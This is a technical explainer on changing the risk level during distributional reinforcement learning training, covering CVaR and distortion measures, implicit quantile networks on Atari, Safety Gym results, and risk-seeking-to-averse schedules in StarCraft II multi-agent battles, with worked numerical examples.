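# Changing the risk level during reinforcement learning training

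## Return distributions, risk levels and the points where a level enters training

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from rewards. At each step the agent observes a state, picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. The return is the total reward from a given point on, usually with later rewards reduced by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Environments are often random, so the same action in the same state can lead to different returns. Standard methods keep only the average of these returns, called the value, and rank actions by it.

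A risk-sensitive agent ranks actions by a feature of the return distribution other than the mean, such as the average of the worst 5% of returns. In the simplest case, the designer chooses this feature once and keeps it fixed. Other methods change it during training. For example, the agent may start out risk-neutral, or even risk-seeking, and reach the designer's cautious setting only late in training. A risk schedule is a rule for making that change, and the target level is the setting that the designer wants the finished policy to optimise.

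### From a return distribution to a risk level

The return distribution is the probability distribution of the return that follows a given action in a given state. The case for learning all of it, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts it, is that two actions can have the same average return and very different risks. An agent learns the distribution in the same step-by-step way as it learns a value, by the distributional Bellman equation:

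$$Z(s,a) \overset{D}{=} R + \gamma Z(S',A')$$

Here Z is the random return, R the immediate reward, S′ the next state and A′ the action the agent takes there. The sign between the two sides means that they have the same distribution. The agent can use the equation to improve its estimate for one state from its estimate for the next. Because the equation contains A′, a return distribution always depends on how the agent chooses its later actions.

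F(z) is the probability that the return is z or less. Its inverse, the quantile function F⁻¹, takes a quantile level τ between 0 and 1 and gives the smallest return z for which F(z) is at least τ. Low levels correspond to bad outcomes and high levels to good ones.

Suppose action A always returns 6, while action B returns 10 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. A's quantile function is 6 at every level τ, and B's is 0 for τ up to 0.2 and 10 above that. B's average return is 8, so a standard agent chooses B.

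Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha F^{-1}(\tau)\,d\tau$$

Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, give this integral as the most fundamental form of the measure, with a minus sign because they count losses. The fraction α is the risk level. At α = 1 the average covers every outcome, so the agent is risk-neutral. A smaller α makes the agent more risk-averse. Papers use different letters for the risk level and differ on whether a higher level means more or less risk aversion. McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, define α as the fraction of worst outcomes but a few lines later average over a fraction 1 − α.

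For B the integral comes to 10 − 2/α when α is above 0.2, and to 0 below.

| Risk level α | CVaR of A | CVaR of B | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 8 | B |
| 0.75 | 6 | 7.33 | B |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 | either |
| 0.25 | 6 | 2 | A |
| 0.2 or less | 6 | 0 | A |

The agent prefers B when α is above 0.5 and A when it is below. A schedule that falls linearly from 1 to 0.25 crosses 0.5 two thirds of the way through, and the agent switches from B to A there. A schedule from 1 to 0.6 never reaches 0.5, so the agent keeps choosing B. Acerbi and Tasche stress in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* that the measure itself changes only a little when α changes a little, whatever the distribution. The choice based on it can still change abruptly, as it does here at 0.5.

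Equal steps in α also change an agent's caution by unequal amounts. *Risk-Averse Learning with Varying Risk Levels* (2025) bounds the change in CVaR by a constant times the change in 1/α. For B, the change in CVaR is exactly 2 times the change in 1/α as long as α stays above 0.2. Lowering α from 1 to 0.75 therefore reduces B's CVaR by 0.67, while lowering it from 0.5 to 0.25 reduces it by 4. When α falls linearly, most of the effect on the agent comes near the end of the schedule.

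Many papers write CVaR as the average return given that the return is at or below the α-quantile. *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* (Tamar, Glassner and Mannor, 2015) uses this formula and assumes continuous returns, for which both forms agree. The formula fails for B, whose returns are not continuous. B's 0.25-quantile is 10 and no outcome is higher, so the formula averages over every outcome and gives 8, the risk-neutral value. Acerbi and Tasche explain that the probability of a return at or below the quantile can be larger than α, so a correct formula has to subtract the excess. With this correction, B's CVaR is again 2.

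CVaR belongs to a larger family of risk measures that use a distortion function h to reweight quantile levels before averaging. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the requirements, which go back to the economist Menahem Yaari: h must increase from h(0) = 0 to h(1) = 1, and it applies to the cumulative probabilities F. For CVaR, h(u) = min(u/α, 1). At α = 0.25, B's 0.2 chance of nothing gets a weight of 0.8 and the payoff of 10 gets the remaining 0.2, so the average is again 2.

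Agents usually do this by sampling. In *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network that takes a quantile level τ as an input and outputs the return at that level. To act risk-neutrally, the agent draws levels uniformly between 0 and 1 and averages the outputs. To act on CVaR, it first multiplies each draw by α, which restricts sampling to what *Quantile Geometry Regularization for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls "the lower-tail quantile region". The map from τ to ατ is the inverse of h on that region, and papers call either one a "distortion". CVaR gives no weight to levels above α, while other distortions change the weights gradually. Some give more weight to higher returns, which a risk-seeking agent needs because CVaR never exceeds the mean.

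### Where a level acts

A designer can put a risk level into four places in an agent: the choice of exploratory actions, the choice of the next action inside the learning target, the weighting of episodes in a policy gradient, and the choice of actions at deployment. The effect of changing the level partway through training depends on where it is used.

The first point where a risk level can enter training is exploration, the choice of actions to gather experience. ORAC, the agent that McCarthy and colleagues built, uses a separate exploratory policy only to sample actions, while it trains another policy for eventual use. Agents of this type keep learning from a replay buffer, a queue of past transitions (state, action, reward, next state). If the exploration level changes, every stored transition stays accurate, because the reward and next state depended on the state and action, not on the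 level. However, a cautious explorer fills the buffer with safe actions, and the imbalance lasts until new experience displaces the old. The values already learned describe the policy meant for eventual use, so in principle they stay correct, though they will be poor where the buffer holds few transitions.

During learning, the agent moves its current estimate towards a learning target. In the networks of Dabney and colleagues, this target is the observed reward plus the discounted return from the next state, assuming the agent there takes the action that ranks best under the chosen distortion. If the distortion changes, the stored transitions remain usable because the agent recomputes the best next action each time it replays one. But the learned distributions are now wrong, because they describe the returns of an agent that keeps acting at the old risk level. In *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement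 Learning*, Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) make this point about agents that learn under one criterion and choose actions under another, where the CVaR computed for the current action leaves out the change in the next action.

The A/B example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the agent can either open a door to reach the choice between A and B or take a certain payment of 4. With α = 1, the agent learns to take B behind the door, so the distribution it stores for opening the door is B's. If the designer then cuts α to 0.25, the agent would correctly switch to A at once behind the door, because nothing follows A or B and their distributions don't depend on later choices. But the stored distribution for opening the door is still B's, whose CVaR is 2. Since 2 is less than 4, the agent takes the 4 and misses the certain 6 from A. Replaying the door transition with A as the next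 action corrects the estimate. In a long chain of decisions with one-step targets, this correction moves back one decision at a time, and if the schedule changes α faster than that, the agent acts on distributions learned under a mix of old levels.

A policy gradient method works without such targets. It adjusts the parameters θ of the policy directly, making actions more or less likely according to how the episodes containing them turned out. Tamar and colleagues worked out the version for CVaR. The agent samples N episodes with its current policy, sorts them by return R, takes the return at position αN as the threshold q, and computes

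$$\frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i:\,R_i \le q}(R_i - q)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(i)$$

where π(i) stands for the probability of the actions in episode i. Episodes above the threshold drop out. Subtracting q is not optional: Tamar and colleagues show that the estimate fails to converge on the true gradient without it, and that the error can be arbitrarily large.

Suppose that the policy picks A and B equally often and that a batch of 400 episodes exactly matches the odds, with 200 sixes from A, and 160 tens and 40 zeros from B. At α = 0.25 the threshold is 6. The update ignores the tens, gives the sixes a weight of zero and gives each of the 40 zeros a weight of −6, so it pushes the policy towards A. At α = 1 the threshold is 10. A's episodes then have a total weight of −800 and B's have −400, so the same batch pushes the policy towards B.

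The basic method samples new episodes for every update and keeps no value estimates, so changing the risk level leaves nothing outdated in storage. (An agent that samples from a different distribution has to reweight each episode by a ratio of probabilities, as Greenberg and colleagues do.) The policy does carry over, so if training at the earlier level has taught it never to try some action, training at the later level has no episodes with that action to learn from. A small α also reduces the number of usable episodes. With α = 0.05, only 20 of 400 remain, which makes the gradient noisier.

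Deployment is the last point where a risk level can enter. An agent that has learned whole return distributions can rank actions by any level at run time, without further training. In *Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Schubert, Rosenhahn and colleagues (2021) select a new level at every step. Changing the level this way leaves stored data and learned values unchanged, which is a problem because the values still assume the old way of acting. Greenberg and colleagues tested this in a small maze where a guard sometimes imposes a large penalty. Measured by the average of the worst 5% of returns, an agent that was risk-neutral throughout scored −73. Applying CVaR only when choosing actions gave −39, with behaviour they described as noisy and seemingly meaningless, and applying it in training too gave −32. This is limited support for consistent training, because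 −32 is the score of an agent that never reaches the goal and incurs only the time penalty, although the agent that used CVaR only when choosing actions did worse than that.

Many methods act in more than one of these places. Dabney and colleagues state that their distortion enters both the learning target and the agent's behaviour. Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues (2019), in *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative*, and Mavrin, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration*, present exploration methods, but the pseudocode for both also uses the exploratory preference to choose the next action inside the target. A schedule presented as an exploration method may therefore also change what the agent learns.

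### Why not train at the target level from the start

One reason is that a cautious learner may never try the good strategy, or may give up on it too soon. At a target level of 0.6, B is the right choice, with a CVaR of 6.67. Suppose a learner starts with the correct value of 6 for A, tries B three times, and then always takes whichever looks better. A single failure in the three tries lowers its estimate of B's CVaR to 4.4. If it applies the target level from the start, it then drops B and collects no more evidence that would correct the mistake. At least one failure occurs in 49% of runs. A learner that ranks by the average during the same three tries keeps B after one failure, with an estimated mean of 6.7, and drops it only after two or more, which happens in 10% of runs.

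McCarthy and colleagues report a failure of this sort in a gridworld with a short risky path to the goal and a long safe one. A risk-neutral agent took the short path, while an existing risk-averse agent took neither and got stuck. They attribute this to overly cautious exploration, which made the agent overestimate the costs along the safe path. The result held only when the guard on the short path appeared rarely enough, so it shows that this failure can happen but not how common it is. Their remedy changes the exploratory policy and keeps α the same. *Risk Perspective Exploration in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2022) instead lowers the risk level itself during training, from risk-seeking to a chosen setting, and reports that performance falls if the change takes too long.

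The other reason is that a tail objective may discard the evidence for a good strategy even when the agent does try it. In the batch of 400 above, the objective discarded all 160 of B's successes at α = 0.25, which did no harm because A was the better action at that level. Discarding episodes does harm when they contain the strategy that the target level favours, a failure that Greenberg and colleagues call blindness to success. Starting at α = 1 keeps those episodes in the update for a while. *CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping* (2026), which studies learning when to stop a random process and take the payoff, gives evidence that this can matter a great deal. When training used the target level of 0.2 from the first iteration, all ten runs collapsed in one setting, and two in ten collapsed in each of several others.

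If an agent has stopped trying an action, exploration can lead it to try the action again while the objective stays at its target risk level. But collecting more good episodes doesn't help an agent whose objective discards them.

### Optimism about ignorance and a taste for chance

Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the environment itself, while epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of data. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) distinguishes them by whether more data would reduce the uncertainty. B yields nothing one time in five, and this uncertainty is aleatoric because it will remain after a million tries. A learner that has tried B only three times also has epistemic uncertainty, because it does not know whether the figure is one in five or one in two.

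A properly learned return distribution contains only aleatoric uncertainty. *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* (2023) makes this distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, as do Dabney and colleagues, who call them intrinsic and parametric. CVaR as defined above is therefore an attitude to aleatoric risk. Greenberg and colleagues nearly reverse the common usage, calling the conditions of the environment epistemic and the agent's own choice of actions aleatoric.

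The distinction matters because exploration methods commonly use optimism in the face of uncertainty, which means treating a little-known action as if it were as good as it could plausibly be. This optimism is a response to epistemic uncertainty and should fade as data come in, but a preference for risk does not fade. B's standard deviation is 4, so after n tries the standard error of its estimated mean is 4/√n. If A's return were 9, an optimist who adds one standard error to B's mean of 8 would prefer B for about sixteen tries and then settle on A. An agent that adds the full standard deviation would score B at 12 and always choose it.

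The two uncertainties are hard to tell apart during training because both widen an unfinished estimate of the return distribution. Mavrin and colleagues built an example with ten slot machines, in which the best machine's payouts have a standard deviation of 1 and the others' have a standard deviation of 5. An agent that adds a bonus for the spread of its estimated distributions shifts to the noisy machines and keeps choosing them. Mavrin and colleagues therefore make the bonus decay over time. ORAC estimates the epistemic part more directly, by training several networks from different starting points on the same data and measuring how much their outputs differ. *A unified uncertainty-aware exploration* (Malekzadeh, Hou and Plataniotis, 2024) reports that treating the two uncertainties as one sum leads to excessive risk-taking and instability.

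An agent can be averse to randomness in its returns and, at the same time, optimistic about actions it has little experience with. Keramati and colleagues hold the CVaR level at its target throughout training and add optimism that shrinks as the agent revisits a state and action. The agent's behaviour therefore changes over time much as it would under a risk schedule, even though its risk level is fixed.

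## Fixed risk distortions in implicit quantile networks on Atari games

A risk schedule needs a family of distortions to move through and some evidence of how an agent performs at each setting. Both come from work on the implicit quantile network (IQN), which Dabney and colleagues introduced in 2018. They trained it on Atari 2600 games under several distortions, keeping each one fixed throughout training. They expected risk-seeking to improve exploration, but the risk-seeking agent did no better than the risk-neutral one and often did worse.

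### How the network learns and where the distortion enters

IQN extends the deep Q-network, an earlier Atari agent that learns one average value per action. Convolutional layers turn the screen into a list of features. IQN uses 64 cosine functions to turn the quantile level τ into a second list of the same length, then multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The remaining layers convert the product into one number per action, the estimated return Z at level τ.

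A learning step starts from a stored transition (s, a, r, s′) and has four parts:

1. The agent draws 32 levels from the distorted distribution, averages Z over them for each action in the next state s′, and picks the action a* with the highest average.
2. It draws two new sets of levels, τᵢ and τ′ⱼ, uniformly between 0 and 1.
3. For every pair of levels it computes an error, the gap between the target and the current estimate:

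$$\delta_{ij} = r + \gamma Z_{\tau'_j}(s',a^*) - Z_{\tau_i}(s,a)$$

4. It adjusts the network to reduce the quantile regression loss, summed over the levels τᵢ and averaged over the levels τ′ⱼ:

$$\rho_{\tau}(\delta) = |\tau - \mathbf{1}\{\delta<0\}|\,\frac{L_\kappa(\delta)}{\kappa}$$

L is quadratic for errors smaller than a threshold κ and linear beyond it. The factor in front weights an error by τ when the target is above the estimate and by 1 − τ when it is below. Action B from the earlier example returns 0 a fifth of the time and 10 otherwise. If the estimate is between 0 and 10 and τ = 0.1, the returns of 10 pull it up with force 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 and the returns of 0 pull it down with force 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, so it moves towards 0, B's true 0.1-quantile. At τ = 0.5, the forces are 0.4 up and 0.1 down, so it moves towards 10, B's true median.

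To choose an action in the game, the agent repeats part 1 for the current state, except that with a small probability it picks an action at random. The distortion therefore affects only a* and the action taken in the game. The levels in the loss are still drawn uniformly, so the network learns the whole return distribution of the policy that the distortion produces.

An agent trained at α = 0.25 therefore still has estimates for the levels above 0.25, so a designer can loosen or reverse its distortion later in a schedule. Lyu and Amato (2018), in *Likelihood Quantile Networks for Coordinating Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write the loss with both sets of levels drawn from the distorted distribution. Implemented as written, this loss would leave the upper levels untrained under CVaR. It would also shift the learned returns downwards, because every target would come from the low end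 of the next state's distribution.

The 32 draws also make the agent's choices noisy. At a risk level of 0.6, where B is the right choice, even an agent with a perfectly trained network would rank B below A in about a quarter of decisions. The agent's behaviour therefore changes gradually when a schedule passes a switching point.

### The distortions

Dabney and colleagues define five distortions. Each turns a uniform draw τ into the quantile level β(τ) at which the agent reads off a return, and a parameter η sets the strength of the distortion. Action A scores 6 under all five. The last column of the table gives the score of action B, whose plain average is 8. Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

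| Distortion | β(τ) | Effect | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPW (η = 0.71) | τ^η / (τ^η + (1 − τ)^η)^(1/η) | damps both tails | 8.65 |
| Wang | Φ(Φ⁻¹(τ) + η) | favours bad outcomes if η < 0, good ones if η > 0 | 6.34 at η = −0.5; 9.10 at η = 0.5 |
| Power | τ^(1/(1+η)) if η ≥ 0; 1 − (1 − τ)^(1/(1−η)) if η < 0 | as for Wang | 6.40 at η = −1; 9.60 at η = 1 |
| CVaR | ητ | drops every level above η | 2 at η = 0.25; 0 at η = 0.1 |
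| Norm | average of η uniform draws | damps both tails | 9.64 at η = 3 |

Wang's formula converts τ to a position on the bell curve, shifts it by η and converts it back. The weight on B's failure is then Φ(−0.84 − η), which rises smoothly from 0.01 at η = 1.5, through its true probability of 0.2 at η = 0, to 0.56 at η = −1. The agent switches from B to A when η falls below about −0.59. Every outcome keeps some weight, though it can be tiny.

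The power formula is easiest to understand when η is a whole number. At η = −1 the agent scores an action by the expected value of the worse of two draws from that action's return distribution, and at η = 1 by the expected value of the better of two. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise treats the maximum of several draws as an estimate of a distortion risk measure.

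The Wang and power distortions suit a schedule that begins risk-seeking and ends risk-averse, because changing a single parameter, η, moves each of them continuously through neutral at η = 0. CVaR can't be risk-seeking, but Lyu and Amato add a mirrored version that averages the best outcomes. In cooperative multi-agent games, they gradually move the parameter of either this version or Wang towards neutral. Their printed formula for the mirrored version, 1 − ητ, is neutral at η = 1 and most risk-seeking near η = 0, which is the reverse of their description. Copying the schedule without checking its direction would therefore make the agent more risk-seeking over time.

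CPW and Norm provide no way to move from risk-seeking to risk-averse behavior. They are also less neutral than "damping both tails" suggests. B's only bad outcome is in the lowest fifth of its distribution, so damping the tails mostly removes it, and Norm gives B a score close to the 9.90 that a strongly risk-seeking Wang distortion (η = 1.5) would give.

CPW comes from cumulative prospect theory, a model of how people weigh gambles. In that theory, the formula applies to probabilities and exaggerates extreme outcomes. Dabney and colleagues took the value 0.71 from a study of human subjects but applied the formula to sampling levels, which reverses its effect. *Stochastic Approximation Methods for Distortion Risk Measure Optimization* (Jiang, Heidergott and colleagues, 2025) applies it to probabilities with almost the same parameter, 0.7, and B then scores 6.8 instead of 8.65. Agents labeled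 "CPW" or "CPT" in different papers may therefore have opposite preferences.

*Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (2026) starts from the 2018 formula for the distorted average and lets the weight on each of a fixed set of quantile levels vary separately. These weights can express preferences that no single CVaR level can, but a schedule would have to specify how every weight changes during training instead of how one number changes.

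### The six-game comparison

Dabney and colleagues tested the distortions on Asterix, Assault, Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man, Q*bert and Space Invaders, the six games they had used to choose the network's design. They reported the ordinary average score, whatever objective the agent had optimised.

The risk-averse agents clearly outperformed the neutral agent on Asterix and Assault. CVaR at 0.1, the more cautious of the two risk-averse settings, lost some performance on Q*bert and Space Invaders. CPW performed almost identically to neutral. The risk-seeking agent, Wang at 1.5, matched the neutral agent at best and did significantly worse on three of the six games.

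The success of the risk-averse agents is more surprising. An agent that perfectly maximised its average score could not score lower on average than one that maximised the average of its worst tenth of outcomes, so risk aversion must have changed how well the agents learned. Dabney and colleagues suggest that it may act as a rule of thumb for staying alive, which goes with higher scores in many games, but they leave the question open. Lyu and Amato similarly suggest that avoiding the end of an episode can make exploration more efficient when a single agent plays for positive rewards. An agent that survives longer does see more of the game, but the comparison recorded scores, not how far into each game the agents got.

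The risk-seeking agent's poor scores are weaker evidence about exploration than they seem. If A always gave a reward of 9, an agent using Wang at 1.5 would still choose B, which it scores at 9.90, and would average 8 however thoroughly it had explored. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) has a similar gridworld, in which riskier paths have a higher best case but a lower average. Its most risk-seeking agents were trained to pursue the maximum return of about 4.5, and they reached it roughly one time in eight. A fair test of exploration would be to train an agent with a risk-seeking distortion for a while, return it to neutral and then compare scores, which Dabney and colleagues didn't do. The 1.5 setting is also extreme, because it cuts the weight of B's failure from 0.2 to 0.01.

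Another complication is that the standard Atari set-up, as *Quantile Geometry Regularization for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* describes it, limits each training reward to the range from −1 to 1. If the 2018 agents followed this convention, a rare large bonus counted for no more than a small one, and a preference for the upper tail was not quite a preference for high scores. Dabney and colleagues returned to the risk-neutral agent for their main comparison on 57 games, so the evidence that risk aversion helps comes from six games at most, and mainly from two.

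### Pessimistic weights in Safety Gym

Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization*, found the same ordering with a different kind of agent in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot reaches goals, presses buttons or pushes a box while avoiding obstacles, with the layout randomised each time. Their policy gradient method sorts a batch of 30 episodes by total reward and weights each episode's contribution by its rank. The risk preference therefore applies to whole episodes, whereas IQN applies its distortion separately in every state.

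They applied Wang's formula to cumulative probabilities, whereas IQN applies it to sampling levels. This reverses the sign of η, so their pessimistic setting of 0.5 corresponds to −0.5 in IQN. At this setting, an episode at the 10th percentile counts about 3.6 times as much as one at the 90th.

The table gives test results for agents trained under three objectives, with five training runs per objective and 1,000 test episodes per run. The "optimistic score" is what the optimistic agents were trained to maximise.

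| Task | Measure | Neutral training | Optimistic training | Pessimistic training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, goals | mean reward | 15.6 | 11.0 | 17.9 |
| | optimistic score | 18.5 | 14.0 | 20.2 |
| Car robot, buttons | mean reward | 11.5 | 8.7 | 16.7 |
| | optimistic score | 16.0 | 13.8 | 20.7 |
| Point robot, pushing | mean reward | 4.1 | 3.2 | 9.3 |
| | optimistic score | 6.1 | 5.2 | 11.8 |

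The optimistic agents scored lowest even on the optimistic measure. This answers the objection to the Atari result, because risk-seeking can explain a low mean but not a low optimistic score. Optimistic training produced worse policies. In every row, the pessimistic agents outscored the neutral ones by more than the reported spread between runs.

Markowitz and colleagues explain this through entropy, a measure of how widely a policy spreads its choices over the available actions. High-reward episodes mostly contain actions that did better than expected, and learning from them concentrates the policy on those actions. Low-reward episodes contain more actions that did worse than expected, and learning from them makes the policy less likely to repeat those actions, which keeps it more varied. The pessimistic agents did keep more variable policies during training. But another method, FOCOPS,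 had consistently higher entropy in a constrained version of the tasks and still earned less reward, so they conclude that exploration can't be the only cause. They think it also matters that a pessimistic agent keeps working on whatever it currently does worst, while an optimistic one keeps improving what it already does well.

The benefit has a limit. In the one environment where η was varied more widely, rewards were similar over a broad range around 0.5 and fell once the agent ignored good outcomes too much. The entropy explanation also doesn't carry over easily to Atari. IQN explores by picking random actions at a rate the distortion doesn't affect, so pessimism doesn't keep the policy varied in a comparable way.

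### Later tests of the choice of distortion

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have compared risk preferences on other tasks, with mixed results. Jiang and colleagues trained agents to manage stock in a supply chain, with 20 runs per objective. The risk-averse agents averaged 851.7, the neutral ones 849.3 and the risk-seeking ones 843.2. Agents trained with the CPT weighting, which in their version stresses both extremes, did best at 853.1. These gaps are small, and the results give little evidence of how often training went wrong, because Jiang and colleagues tested the best policy from each run. Unlike in Safety Gym, the risk-seeking agents had the best 90th-percentile result. Jiang and colleagues attribute the advantage of attending to bad outcomes to the task, in which demand caps profits but losses from overstocking have no limit.

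*RiskPO* (2025) reports a sharper contrast between risk-seeking and risk-averse objectives in training a language model on math problems. The entropy of the model's outputs fell steeply with the risk-seeking objective, but with the risk-averse one it fell at first and then held steady. The share of problems solved at the first attempt also rose from 52% to 56% with the risk-averse objective, although the risk-seeking version was ahead before step 50.

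*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Buffered Quantile Objectives* (2026) found the opposite ordering in a task about when to sell an asset. Its method lost less expected return than two standard policy gradient methods when it targeted the 0.9 quantile, and more when it targeted the 0.1 quantile. These losses include rewards lost to exploratory actions during training, and the paper warns that the differences may reflect data collection as well as risk preference.

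Two other results from 2026 show the trade-off that textbook theory predicts, in which caution lowers the average return. *RS-Diffuser* (2026) applied the risk level only after training. In its simulated running task, more caution raised the worst-case average and lowered the mean. In *Risk-Sensitive Mission Planning for Multi-Target On-Orbit Inspection via Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a stronger penalty on variance cut the mean return from 8.96 to 6.66 and raised the 10th percentile from −1.21 to 2.42. The risk-neutral agent in that study already earned about 96% of the highest mean available at its variance.

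Risk aversion may raise the average only when it corrects a fault in learning, which would reconcile these findings. An agent that is near its optimum or has finished training has no such fault to correct, so risk aversion would only lower its average. This is a guess, since none of these experiments varied the quality of learning and the risk preference separately.

There is therefore little evidence that risk-seeking agents explore better when their risk preference stays fixed throughout training. A preference for the upper tail leads an agent to actions with variable returns, which are not necessarily the actions it knows least about, and in a policy gradient it can narrow the range of actions the agent tries. A schedule rests on a weaker assumption, that risk-seeking helps early in training and does no harm if it ends early enough. The early lead in *RiskPO* is consistent with that assumption,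 but it comes from two separate training runs with fixed objectives, and a model whose entropy has already collapsed may not recover when the objective changes.

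## Decaying from risk-seeking to risk-averse play in StarCraft

*Risk Perspective Exploration in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, a 2022 workshop paper by Oh, Kim and Yun, uses a very simple schedule to make agents risk-seeking early in training. The agents start by ranking actions on the best quarter of their return distributions and end by ranking them on the whole distribution or the worst quarter. They were tested in small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, where a separate agent controls each unit on one side and the game's own program controls the enemy.

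### The moving range

As in IQN, each agent scores an action by averaging returns at sampled quantile levels, but it draws the levels uniformly between a lower and an upper bound. The bounds start at 0.75 and 1. The lower bound then falls linearly to 0, which makes the agent risk-neutral, and schedules with a risk-neutral target stop there. For a risk-averse target, the upper bound then falls linearly from 1 to 0.25 and stays there for the rest of training. In this last phase, the score is CVaR with the upper bound as the risk level α.

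The table shows the averse schedule applied to the earlier choice between A (always 6) and B (10 with probability 0.8, otherwise 0), assuming both bounds move at the same speed.

| Share of schedule completed | Sampling range | Score of B | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.75 to 1 | 10 | B |
| One quarter | 0.375 to 1 | 10 | B |
| Half | 0 to 1 | 8 | B |
| Three quarters | 0 to 0.625 | 6.8 | B |
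| End | 0 to 0.25 | 2 | A |

These bounds come from section 4.1 of the paper, on the experiments. In section 3.2, on the method, the lower bound instead stays at 0 while the upper bound falls from 1 to 0. An agent following that description would start out risk-neutral and never seek risk, so the description in section 3.2 is probably a mistake.

Oh, Kim and Yun modelled the schedule on ε-greedy exploration, in which an agent acts at random with probability ε and ε decays as training proceeds. Both schedules shift the agent from gathering experience to using it. Unlike a random action, which ignores what the agent has learned, a risk-seeking action depends on the agent's estimate of the upper tail. The method keeps the random actions and uses the moving range to choose the others.

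### How DMIX combines the team's distributions

Sun, Lee and Lee (2021), in *DFAC Framework*, designed the learning algorithm, DMIX, for teams that train together but act separately. The team receives one shared reward. Each agent k has an implicit quantile network that outputs a distribution Zₖ with mean Qₖ, and DMIX combines these into a distribution for the team's return:

$$Z_{\text{team}} = M(Q_1,\dots,Q_K) + \sum_{k=1}^{K}(Z_k - Q_k)$$

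M is a network whose output never falls when one of its inputs rises, so when each agent picks its action with the highest mean, the team's joint action also has the highest mean. The sum adds the agents' spreads level by level, as if all the agents had good or bad luck at the same time.

DMIX handles means and spreads separately because M can be non-linear, and a non-linear function can change which option has the higher mean. *A Unified Framework for Factorizing Distributional Value Functions for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the example of a guaranteed return of 2 and a gamble with an even chance of 0 or 3. The guaranteed return has the higher mean, 2 against 1.5, but after an exponential transformation the gamble does, 10.54 against 7.39.

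The guarantee that agents' choices agree with the team's holds only when actions are ranked by their mean, and a risk schedule makes agents rank them by something else. Suppose one agent's action X has a mean of 2 and a worst-quarter average of 1.5, while Y has a mean of 3 and a worst-quarter average of 1. A risk-averse agent picks X. If M triples this agent's mean, X contributes 6 − 0.5 = 5.5 to the team's worst-quarter average and Y contributes 9 − 2 = 7, so the team should prefer Y. *Cooperative Energy Scheduling of Multi-Microgrids Based on Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the general point that CVaR does not add up across agents, so standard ways of splitting a team's value don't make its members risk-averse in the way the team intends. Sun and colleagues also allow the spread term, which the schedule relies on, to be rough, since its main purpose is to help the network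 learn the mean.

### Win rates on eight maps

Kim and Yun trained DMIX for 8 million steps on each of eight maps, with five runs per setting. They compared agents with fixed risk-neutral or risk-averse settings to agents whose schedules ended at those settings, and tried schedules of 10,000, 25,000 and 50,000 steps. Most map names list the units, so 6h_vs_8z sets six Hydralisks against eight Zealots. The table gives the final share of battles won.

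| Map | Difficulty | Neutral, fixed | Neutral, scheduled | Averse, fixed | Averse, scheduled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z | easy | 0.951 | 0.948 | 0.951 | 0.988 |
| 3s5z | easy | 0.822 | 0.849 | 0.977 | 0.982 |
| 5m_vs_6m | hard | 0.607 | 0.718 | 0.696 | 0.792 |
| 3s_vs_5z | hard | 0.422 | 0.604 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| corridor | super hard | 0.533 | 0.662 | 0.122 | 0.320 |
| 6h_vs_8z | super hard | 0.235 | 0.340 | 0.084 | 0.124 |
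| MMM2 | super hard | 0.044 | 0.518 | 0.002 | 0.607 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | super hard | 0.006 | 0.0 | 0.013 | 0.086 |

The schedule raised the win rate in 13 of the 16 comparisons, with by far the largest gain on MMM2. With a neutral target, it brought no gain on 2s3z, where fixed agents already won 95% of battles, or on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, where almost no agents won. With an averse target on 3s_vs_5z, neither the scheduled nor the fixed agents won any battles. Winning that map requires kiting, or luring enemies along while staying out of reach. On another kiting map, risk-averse agents attacked more and moved less than the others, so an averse target may rule out the winning tactic regardless of how training begins. On corridor, the scheduled averse agents also won less often than the fixed neutral ones, so the choice of target mattered more than the schedule.

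According to the paper, agents that stayed risk-seeking throughout failed on every map, though it gives no figures for this result. These agents tended to keep moving instead of attacking. Moving can keep a unit alive for a better outcome later, but it earns no immediate reward.

A follow-up paper, *Toward Risk-based Optimistic Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2023), reports nearly the same win rates with their spreads, so the runs are probably the same. On MMM2, the agents scheduled to become risk-averse had a win rate of 60.7% ± 40.2, which suggests that they learned to win in some runs and hardly did in others. If these spreads are standard deviations over five runs, MMM2 is the only map where the gains clearly exceed the noise.

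The comparison also favours the schedule because its length could be tuned, while the fixed agents had nothing to tune. On corridor, the neutral runs varied by about 26 percentage points. The reported gain is 13 points, but with that much variation, picking the best of three five-run averages would add about 10 points even if scheduling had no effect.

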